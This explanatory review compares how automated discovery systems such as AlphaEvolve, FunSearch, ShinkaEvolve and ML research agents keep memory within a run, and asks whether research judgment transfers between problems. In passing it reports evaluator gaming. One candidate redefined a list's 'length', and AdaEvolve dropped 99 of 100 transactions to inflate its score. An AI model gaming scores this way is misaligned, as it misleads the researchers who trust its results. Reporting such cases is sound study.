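# Search memory within one problem and research judgment across problems in automated discovery systems

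## What a discovery system is given and what it can keep

An automated discovery system is software that looks for new solutions to a problem in mathematics, science or engineering by writing many possible solutions and testing each one. In most current systems, a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) writes the solutions, usually as computer code, and an ordinary program scores them. One search may involve thousands of attempts, with later attempts building on the stored results of earlier ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of them and beat it on several.

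A chemist who has run a thousand experiments on one reaction will usually do better on a different reaction too. Researchers call this research judgment, or taste. It isn't clear whether a discovery system gains anything similar from a thousand attempts at one problem. Much depends on what a person gives the system at the start and what it keeps at the end.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a convenient system to examine because Google documents it publicly. InfoQ (2026) reported its general release in July 2026 as a product any Google Cloud customer can run on their own code.

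### Once round the loop

Google's beginner's tutorial for AlphaEvolve starts with the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A *problem* here means one objective with its own way of scoring answers. The user has a starting program that puts one circle in the middle of the square, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring. The program never positions the 26th circle, which ends up by a corner. The user also has an *evaluator*, a program that runs each proposed solution and returns its score, in this case the sum of the radii.

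Then the loop starts. The *scaffold*, the code around the language model, picks an earlier program and puts it into a prompt with the problem description. The *base model*, the language model that proposes solutions, returns an altered version, or *mutation*. The evaluator runs this new *candidate* and scores it. The scaffold stores the program with its score, and later prompts can use both. If two circles overlap, the evaluator returns minus infinity and a short error message, which also goes into later prompts. AlphaEvolve tends to pick high-scoring programs to modify next. A *run* lasts from the first candidate until the budget runs out, which in the tutorial happens after ten candidates. For real work, Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 candidates and going up to thousands for hard problems.

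Google's service provides the language models, the database of programs and the component that assembles prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The user has to bring the rest. Going by Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* and its companion pages, that means:

- A problem description of at most 5,000 characters, plus a title and the name of a programming language. AlphaEvolve puts the description into its prompts.
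- A starting program that already works. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* excludes incomplete or non-functional code. The user marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and, as Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* explains, the code outside the markers stays fixed.
- An evaluator, which the user writes and runs on machines of their own choosing.
- A budget: a maximum number of candidates, anywhere from 2 to 100,000, and the number to work on in parallel. A time limit also applies, 24 hours by default and never more than seven days.

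The user may add background reading, choose the models and adjust how the search picks programs to modify. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding assistant configure an experiment, run it and monitor its progress.

The need for an evaluator restricts the system more than any other requirement. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* states that AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each answer. For users who can tell a good answer from a bad one but can't write a formula for the difference, Google suggests having an expert compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each. The user then fits a statistical model to those choices and uses it as the score, so the expert's preferences are fixed before the search begins.

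The tutorial's next problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through 50 cities. The evaluator averages the route length over five fixed maps, each an *instance* of the problem. To switch to this problem, the user replaces the starting program and the score. The second run inherits a settings file from the first, with the project name, the budget and the number of parallel workers.

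### Where experience can stay

*Within-problem memory* is anything a system stores during a run and uses later in the same run. A system can store it in five places.

The prompt is the shortest-lived of the things a discovery system is given. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, AlphaEvolve's prompts combine the user's background text, some earlier programs and feedback from the evaluator. The scaffold assembles a new prompt for each proposal, and the old one has no further effect. Some newer systems use an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, and let its prompt grow at each step. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), this longer prompt is still discarded during the run, when one agent session ends and a fresh one takes over. This is partly because rereading a very long prompt at every step costs more than starting again, and partly so that the new agent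 isn't committed to the old one's reasoning. Every past attempt stays in a database that the new agent can query.

That database of programs normally outlasts the run. AlphaEvolve logs the full source code and scores of every mutation, and Google Cloud lets users search these records afterwards or resume a finished experiment. A new experiment, however, makes a *cold start*, with nothing from earlier runs in its memory. A user who wanted a *warm start*, with a memory that earlier runs have filled, might try the crude method of using the best program from an earlier run as the new starting program. Google advises against starting with a program that is already close to optimal, because it leaves the search very little room to improve.

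So "survives" can mean that a file still exists or that the next run uses it, and often the file exists but the next run doesn't use it. Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) write in *EvoMem* that current systems of this type mostly treat each run as self-contained. A run may find a trick for keeping a calculation numerically stable, or a rule for discarding hopeless cases early. Either one remains somewhere in the evolved programs and logs, but the next run often has to rediscover it, even on a related problem.

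A system can have a language model describe the ideas behind its better programs and use those descriptions to guide later proposals. But these notes are usually lost when the run ends, too. The search procedure in *ExpEvolve* (2026), for example, starts each task by emptying its memory of ideas. EvoMem is an exception because it extracts notes after a run finishes so that later runs can retrieve them.

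The base model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, persist unchanged through an AlphaEvolve run, because users pick one or two Gemini models from a list and the documented settings include no way to train them. Other systems use *test-time training*, which updates the weights on the problem being solved. What the model learns this way lasts only if somebody saves the updated weights and uses them again.

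The last place a system can keep what it learns is the scaffold's own code, which remains after every run but usually hasn't changed. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the code for the search strategy, including the rules for which program to modify next, how to modify it and which other programs to show alongside it. The evolved strategy is a file, so it could in principle be reused on a second problem.

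More often, people carry the lessons over. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind worked on kissing numbers (the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping). Asking AlphaEvolve directly for the arrangement of spheres worked less well than asking for a program that searches for one within a time limit. The team had to notice this and similar lessons themselves and write them into the instructions of the assistant that helps newcomers set up experiments. The lessons now reach every problem that a newcomer brings to the assistant.

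### The parts of research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. The definition should also include knowing when to stop, because a researcher who can't abandon a dead end will waste many well-designed experiments on it.

A person typically chooses the problem before a run begins. Georgiev and colleagues selected 67 problems from the mathematical literature. Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments on their own questions.

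Experimental design is also mostly settled, because the evaluator determines what the run measures, but designing the evaluator can take careful thought. One of the mathematicians wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional space) as possible. Scoring by the number of cuts gave the search no guidance, since five cuts that missed only a few edges scored the same as five that missed most of them. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit and chose a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first.

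The system still does some of the experimental design. Every candidate is a small experiment, and the base model decides what to try. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents also generate their own test inputs between formal evaluations, measure how programs behave on them, and try out changes before submitting anything. They are designing experiments in a fairly ordinary sense, although the objective still comes from outside the system.

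Interpretation is similarly divided between the person and the system. The person decides in advance that a higher score is better, and during the run the scaffold and the base model act on scores and error messages without help. A person still has to work out what a high score means. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, one candidate scored well by creating a new kind of list and redefining its "length". Even when a result was legitimate, the mathematicians had to determine whether it was a lucky configuration or a new strategy, which no evaluator could do for them.

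Stopping is the simplest of the four. The user sets the budget beforehand, and the run ends when the budget runs out. The user also decides whether to pause the run. Google Cloud recommends pausing to rework the problem description or the penalties if the scores show no clear trend after roughly 1,550 candidates.

### Five distances

Experience from a run could be useful close by or a long way off. It helps to give the distances names.

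1. **Later in the same run.** An early candidate in the circle problem lets two circles overlap, the evaluator returns a message about it, and later candidates avoid the mistake.

2. **A new run on the same problem.** Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* tell users to expect this, since most interesting cases take more than one run, with changes to the background text, the marked blocks or the scoring in between. Georgiev and colleagues had a striking case with Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set small. In a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first managed to leave out only on the order of q log q of them. The researchers ran it again and told it that leaving out about q√q was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction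 of that number, and eventually it reached the full figure. The hint came from published mathematics, though, and a person typed it in. The first run had contributed nothing to it.

3. **A similar problem.** Volkov and colleagues collected notes from runs on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, and their test problems include the kissing number in 12.

4. **A problem from another field.** A lesson from packing circles would have to help with, say, speeding up code for a graphics chip. EvoMem's memory holds notes from both kinds of work, although a filter first selects the earlier tasks that look relevant to the current one.

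5. **A setting with no evaluator, where the problem itself must be chosen.** One of the 11 mathematicians decided that a question about matrix connectivity deserved a series of short trial runs and then several runs of more than a day. Nothing scored that decision when it was made. A system working at this distance would have to make such decisions for itself.

The boundary between the same problem and a similar one is a little arbitrary, because it depends on how someone writes the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report much better results when a single experiment covers many sizes and dimensions of a geometric problem. One evaluator scores all of them, so any learning from one size to another happens within the run. If each size had its own experiment, the same learning would have to transfer between problems.

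*Cross-problem transfer* means that experience on other problems makes work on a new problem better or faster, so it begins at the third distance. Experience can also make work on a new problem worse, which is called *negative transfer*. For example, a trick that works for circles may send a search on graphics code in a useless direction.

People already carry some judgment from one problem to the next. Georgiev and colleagues found that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve the more they used it, across problems from number theory to geometry. They also say that it always performed much better when used by an expert in the subject than by a non-expert. These are the researchers' impressions of their own work, and they did not test them with a controlled comparison. Still, they are what one would expect if much of the judgment belonged to the user, who remembers earlier problems when a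 new run starts without any memory of them.

Discovery systems can accumulate a great deal within a single run. It is unclear whether this tells us anything about how they would do on a similar problem, on a problem from another field, or when nobody has chosen the problem for them.

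## Evolutionary search and its database of programs

Most current discovery systems build up a database of programs and their scores during a run. The model for this design is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on open problems in mathematics. Other researchers had already used language models to mutate code, for example to design simulated robots that travel as far as possible over rough terrain, but FunSearch found previously unknown mathematical objects. Later systems kept much of its design.

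### How FunSearch works

One of its problems is to find as large a cap set as possible in an n-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible collections to check one by one.

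In FunSearch, the researchers write most of the program, a fixed part they call the skeleton. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that wouldn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that gives each point its priority, rather than listing the points itself. At the start of a run, this function returns the same number for every point.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a fixed skeleton improved results, although it rules out some programs that might have been good, because the model doesn't use attempts rewriting, and possibly breaking, code that people already know how to write.

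The loop then goes like this:

1. The scaffold picks an *island* at random. An island is a separate population of programs. All islands start with a copy of the same program and then evolve apart.
2. It picks two programs from that island, favouring high scores.
3. It puts both into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It names them "priority_v0" and "priority_v1" and adds the first line of an empty function named "priority_v2". The model fills in the empty function, and a better version is the natural way to continue the series.
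4. The evaluator runs the new program on several inputs, such as several values of n, and combines the scores, for instance by taking the mean.
5. If the program crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer, the scaffold throws it away. Otherwise the scaffold stores it on the island that its two parents came from.

Two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and adding more than two brought little extra.

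To pick a program from an island, FunSearch first groups the island's programs by their scores on each input. Two functions that produce cap sets of the same sizes in every dimension go into the same cluster, however differently they are written. The scaffold chooses a cluster and then a program inside it, with a preference for shorter programs. If every program had the same chance instead, and an island held a hundred near-copies of one function and a single example of a different approach, the scaffold would almost never pick the different one.

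The chance of choosing cluster i depends on its score s_i and on a number T called the temperature:

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

If two clusters have scores of 10 and 8 and the temperature T is 2, their weights are exp(5), about 148, and exp(4), about 55. The better cluster has a 148/203, or about 73%, chance of being chosen, and the other has 27%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 110 and 108 would give the same probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the split becomes 88% to 12%, and at 0.5 it becomes 98% to 2%.

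FunSearch steadily lowers the temperature as an island gains programs, and resets it to the starting value each time the island has gained a fixed number of them. The search on each island therefore alternates between trying weaker programs fairly often and concentrating on the best ones.

Every four hours, the scaffold ranks the islands by their best program and deletes every program on the worse half. It restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A large population can get stuck when no small change to any of its programs helps, and then starting again is more useful than keeping the old programs.

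FunSearch's memory therefore holds only working programs and their scores, with no failed programs or explanations. The base model was Codey, a Google model trained on code, and its weights never changed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of context about the problem. They describe it as a source of diverse programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". If they are right, nearly everything FunSearch gains during a run is in the database.

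With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it. The runs were independent repetitions, so none could build on a good idea from another.

### Larger programs and richer prompts

AlphaEvolve followed FunSearch about a year and a half later, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. FunSearch needed millions of samples, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and an evaluation can take hours.

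The model usually writes edits instead of rewriting the whole file. Each edit gives an exact passage to find and the text to replace it with. The prompts can evolve too. A language model suggests instructions and context for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in a second database and evolves them much as it evolves the programs.

The main database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older method that sorts candidates into types and keeps the best of each type. Novikov and colleagues found that recording several scores for each program often improved the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied programs.

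On many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve keeps the best construction found so far as well as the programs. Each program is a search procedure that is given this construction and has a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The most successful procedures early in the run are good at making large gains from a random start, while later ones are good at making small improvements to a construction that is already close to the best known. The final construction can therefore depend on a whole series of procedures, and the last one may work poorly from scratch.

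AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication shows how changes accumulate within a run. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It started from a standard numerical optimisation program and changed the starting values, the optimiser and the function being minimised across 15 mutations. The model seems unlikely to have produced all of these changes in one attempt.

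None of this changes the base model, a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Novikov and colleagues call it "a natural next step" to distil AlphaEvolve's gains into the next generation of base models, which would mean training a model on what the whole system achieves so that the model can do more unaided. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too, but they report no experiment.

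AlphaEvolve did speed up Gemini's training by finding a faster way to divide up a matrix calculation used in it. This sped up the calculation by 23% on average and cut total training time by 1%, but it didn't teach Gemini anything from AlphaEvolve's runs.

AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so outside researchers mostly study open-source relatives. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, reproduces the AlphaEvolve loop with islands and an archive of programs. *TurboEvolve* (2026), one of the systems built on OpenEvolve, asks the model for several different programs in a single response so that one invalid program doesn't waste the whole prompt.

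Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes several ways of choosing a program to modify. One gives each program a weight equal to a score term multiplied by a novelty term, 1/(1 + number of offspring). A program with a middling score and no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A program with a very high score has a score term close to 1, but if it already has nine offspring, its weight is only about 0.1. The first program is then about five times as likely to be chosen.

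ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with the stored ones before running it. If the code is nearly identical to something in the database, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the scaffold can reject the program without evaluating it. The scaffold tracks which base models have produced the largest improvements and calls those more often. Periodically, a model also summarises what has worked and adds recommendations to the prompts. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result within 150 samples.

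### A better program from an unchanged searcher

FunSearch produced something that looks a lot like learning that transfers. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve a new rule on randomly generated lists of items, each the same length as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard test sets. They then tested the rule on all four sets.

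The new rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum on OR1, against 5.81% for best fit. On OR4, which has the longest lists, it used 2.47% more, against 4.94% for best fit. So its advantage grew on lists much longer than any the search had used. The new rule does better because it puts an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise it prefers a bin that will have more space left, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item is likely to fill.

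The bin packing rule that FunSearch found generalises to new instances of the problem, but finding it did not change FunSearch itself. A later run on the cap set problem would have started with the same model weights, a database holding one trivial program, and prompts containing nothing about bin packing.

AlphaEvolve's industrial results are similar. Google evolved a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres, using a simulator built on past workloads, and then tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. For the calculation in Gemini's training, Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes they had collected for the search and the other half for testing. In both cases, the search produced a program that worked on new inputs and that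 people could use on its own.

Programs that improve on the tests used during search can get worse on other tests for the same problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Some runs were on programming contests with public tests for use during the search and private tests for the final ranking. For two of the four systems, programs that had improved on the public tests got worse on the private ones in at least 30% of the contests examined. In one contest, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

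When a search tries dozens of designs on a noisy test and keeps the top scorer, that design is often just the luckiest. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with up to ten calls to a small language model, and reported that it also helped on questions from other years. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, re-examined procedures of this sort and found that the accuracy of every automatically designed one fell by more than 10% between the questions used in the search and a later year's questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5%, and was more accurate on the later questions than any of the designed procedures. The later questions were probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method, but the designed procedures'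 extra loss is what one would expect from selecting on a noisy test.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and preparing a problem took them no more than a few hours on average. This shows that the method is general, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve gets better from one problem to the next. FunSearch's packing rule is easy to misread in much the same way.

They found AlphaEvolve most effective "across a broad portfolio of loosely related problems", such as packing problems. This is probably because people can reuse a set-up with little effort across many similar problems and see where it succeeds. Work on one packing problem is less likely to have helped with the next, since an AlphaEvolve run normally starts from scratch.

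In the FunSearch work, people carried an insight from one search to the next by reading the code. The researchers were looking for a better lower bound on a number that describes how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. The previous record was 2.2180, and a program from FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the next search to symmetric objects, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

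Georgiev and colleagues had the impression that expert advice made a large difference, and Gideoni and colleagues ran a small test of a similar idea. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggestions to place circles at the corners, put larger circles in the middle, and use particular optimisation software. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three out of three runs. With a prompt containing hardly any of this knowledge, it did so in one out of three. Six runs are too few to settle much, but they show how a person's experience can contribute to a system's score.

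### How much the stored history contributes

All these systems could run without a memory. The scaffold would send the model the same prompt thousands of times and keep the best program. If this worked equally well, the database would be adding very little, and a long run would succeed mostly by making many independent attempts.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two problems, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. In the "no evolution" version, the model gets the same initial program every time. Over the same computing budget, this version's performance curve stays below the full system's on both problems, as does that of a version with no background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, switching off the evolved prompts, using only a small model, and letting the search change just one part of the program each made the results worse. Novikov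 and colleagues call each loss significant, but they show the results as curves averaged over three runs, and two problems is a small sample for a system meant to be general-purpose.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from telecommunications, in a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between different kinds of traffic. Every method used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had ten runs of 64 proposals each. Prompting alone improved little after the first few proposals, while evolution, which drew 16 initial programs and then made 12 rounds of four mutations, kept improving with more proposals.

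Gideoni and colleagues made the most direct comparison, and their results offer less support for the database. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods $20 each on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first simple method, independent sampling, has no memory. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It has a memory but ignores the scores when choosing what to show.

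Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. Independent sampling, which has no memory, did so on four and lost on the other five. The paper's title fairly describes the two baselines taken together, but it fits independent sampling less well.

The comparison between the two simple methods is more useful for judging the value of a memory, because both used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same budget. In the scores that Gideoni and colleagues list, sequential sampling did better on four problems, independent sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. Sequential sampling also did better on seven of ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. Showing the model some earlier programs therefore seems to help. Whether selecting them by score helps is less clear, since ShinkaEvolve's careful selection brought no consistent advantage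 over a random choice.

Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor direction, a risk that independent sampling avoids because no sample depends on earlier ones.

This comparison has limits. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, because the experiments were expensive, and it used a mixture of Gemini models that included cheaper ones. A $20 budget may also be too small to show the benefit of a database. Results for the kissing number in 11 dimensions give this some support. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, the two simple methods reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its lead can't be attributed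 to the database alone. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work on proving theorems, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. That system still evolved its programs, though, so its results don't show how well independent sampling would do.

In one case, Gideoni and colleagues made a much larger difference by changing the problem and leaving the search alone. For an inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three of the group's methods had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The group then rewrote the evaluator to cover a wider class of functions and make it easier to optimise, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Recognising that a problem is badly posed takes research judgment, which in this case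 came entirely from people.

Another way to measure the value of history is to compare one long run with many short ones on the same total budget. If each attempt gained a lot from the attempts before it, long runs should usually win. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. They then used the logs to work out what every combination of fewer or shorter runs would have achieved.

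No single way of dividing a fixed number of proposals between more runs and longer runs was best in every case. On a task about placing language models on shared hardware, with about 800 proposals allowed, the best plan for EvoX, which rewrites its own search strategy, was four runs of 196 steps. For OpenEvolve it was 36 runs of 22 steps. On a task about scheduling database transactions, a third system, AdaEvolve, stopped improving after 40 steps. The number of runs could also change which system looked best. On a data transfer task, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. Most papers in this field report one run, or at most three, so a claim that one kind of memory beats another may not hold if the experiment is repeated a few more times.

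More runs also gave the systems more chances to exploit flaws in the evaluator. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored over four times as much as any earlier program by scheduling one transaction and dropping the other 99. The evaluator never checked that a schedule included every transaction.

Georgiev and colleagues report evidence on both sides of this question. For one inequality, their cheapest way to beat the published bound was many runs with an inexpensive model, which cost a few dollars in total. They also varied the number of parallel threads AlphaEvolve used to work on proposals. It reached the goal sooner with 20 threads than with two, but needed more model calls overall. This may be because almost every proposal can use the results of all earlier ones when there are only two threads, while many proposals are made before the latest results are in when there are 20. If so,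 up-to-date history saves some model calls.

EvoTrace contains 121 evolutionary search runs of 100 steps each, covering 16 problems and five language models. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the best program in each run back to the starting program and found a median of six generations on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the other programs were on branches that were dead ends. Those branches may still be useful for ruling out approaches, but the best program typically built on only a short chain of earlier ones.

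About 30% of the lines of code that the model added during the runs were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically about five steps before. In 118 of the 121 runs, this share grew as the run went on. Some of this repetition may be sensible, because undoing a bad change also restores old lines. But it suggests that the systems have a poor memory for what they have already discarded. The database holds the full history, but the model's prompt contains only the few programs that the scaffold puts there.

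Pelleriti and colleagues also sorted the edits by type. The most common type was changing numerical settings, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. The systems less often brought in an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed the overall approach, although these edits were more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the prompt from each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. They conclude that the improvement is broadly reproducible from the prompt, so the stored context matters more than the luck of one sample. The 76% figure doesn't quite show this, because it is a share of the whole score and not of the improvement. If the parent program already had 75% of the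 new score, a replay that reached 76% would have reproduced almost none of the improvement.

Their last experiment bears most directly on what a long run accumulates. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the numerical settings, leaving each program's structure fixed. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose which values to try next, with 24 evaluations per program. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 did as well or better. In one run, on placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps. Tuning a program from the middle of that run produced a score of 0.886.

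On these problems, much of what the later steps added was better numbers for an existing program. The stored history helped find those numbers, although a conventional method could have done the same with little compute. Numbers that work well for placing points in a triangle are unlikely to help much on another problem.

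## Tree search in machine learning research agents

Agents that build machine learning models can rarely make thousands of attempts, because a single attempt may require hours of training. MLEvolve, a 2026 agent, makes at most 500 in a 12-hour run. With so few attempts, the agent's choice of which earlier one to return to matters a good deal. Many of these agents store their attempts as a tree, in which each new program branches off from the one it modifies.

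The usual test for these agents is MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. As Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLEvolve*, the tasks involve text, images, sound and tables, and an experienced engineer would need anywhere from under two hours to over ten to solve one. An agent gets the task description and the data, and normally has 24 hours. A grading program compares the agent's predictions with hidden answers and awards any bronze, silver or gold medal they would have earned against the human competitors. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent wins a medal.

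The data with hidden answers is the *test set*. The agent can't use it to score candidates during the run, so it scores them on a *validation set*, which it sets aside from its training data.

### Drafting, debugging and improving

Much of the basic design comes from AIDE, which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIDE*. Each node of its tree holds a complete Python script with its validation score, or with the error output if the script crashed. The language model adds nodes in three ways:

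- *Drafting* writes a new solution from scratch and so starts a new branch.
- *Debugging* repairs a script that crashed, using its error log.
- *Improving* makes a single change to a working script, such as a different training method, so that any change in the score has an obvious cause.

AIDE follows a fixed rule to decide whether to draft a new script, debug a broken one or improve a working one. It first writes a set number of drafts. After that, it debugs a broken script if there is one it hasn't already tried to repair too many times. Otherwise, it usually improves the script with the best score. The prompt contains a short summary of earlier attempts and their results, because the full history would soon become too long. At the end, AIDE returns the script with the best validation score.

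In OpenAI's tests with GPT-4o as the base model, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of the competitions, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar tree for whole research projects that end in a written paper. Its nodes also hold plots and a language model's comments on the results. If the code crashes or a second model flags the plots as unclear, the system marks the node as buggy. With a fixed probability, the system picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node based on its scores, training behaviour and plots. A project goes through four stages: a working prototype, tuning of its settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The best node from each stage becomes the root of the next stage's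 tree.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. People still supplied some of the research judgment. They picked three ideas from about forty the system had proposed, ran the system several times on each, and chose the best manuscript from each set of runs.

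### Which branch to try next

AIDE tends to improve the best script it has, so it might never return to a better method that scored lower at first. This may happen when the first draft using the better method needs tuning and a draft using a simpler method outscores it.

A common remedy is a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees). It belongs to Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The rule gives each branch a value, and the search goes to the branch with the highest one:

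value = mean score + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has visited the branch, N is the number of visits to all the branches together, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours branches that it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.3 and the search has made 20 visits to three branches:

| Branch | Visits (n) | Mean score | Bonus | Value |
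|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Second | 3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Third | 5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The first branch has the better mean, but the search goes to the second because three visits are too few to rule it out. If three more attempts on the second branch also average 0.62, that branch's value falls to about 0.84. The first branch is still at about 0.85, so the search goes back to it.

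These visit counts apply only to the branches of one task. For example, twelve visits to a branch might mean that the agent has tried twelve versions of a neural network on a set of bird recordings. A competition to predict house prices has no such branch, and its score may be an error in dollars instead of an accuracy.

*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adds training time to the rule. Its agent, also called MARS, rescales each score so that the worst result so far in the run is 0 and the best is 1, then multiplies the rescaled score by (t/L)^−0.07, where t is the program's running time and L is the time limit. For example, if two solutions have a rescaled score of 0.80 and the limit is four hours, the one that takes all four hours stays at 0.80, while the one that finishes in an hour gets about 0.88. With this adjustment, 19.5% of the solutions MARS tried beat the best one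 so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The difference is fairly small given the margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points.

MLEvolve averages points instead of scores. A program earns −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs without beating the best in its branch, and 2 if it sets a new best there. For the first half of the run, MLEvolve uses only UCT. It then gradually uses UCT less, and in the last 30% of the run only about one step in five uses it. The other steps start from one of the three best programs in the whole tree, and the top program gets about 55% of those steps.

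It isn't clear how much these refinements help. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks. A simple agent that always tries to improve its best solution so far nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the other four. The simple approach tended to do better on tasks where many changes bring an improvement, while broader search tended to do better on tasks where few do. A seventh agent, which broadens its search only when progress stalls, beat all six.

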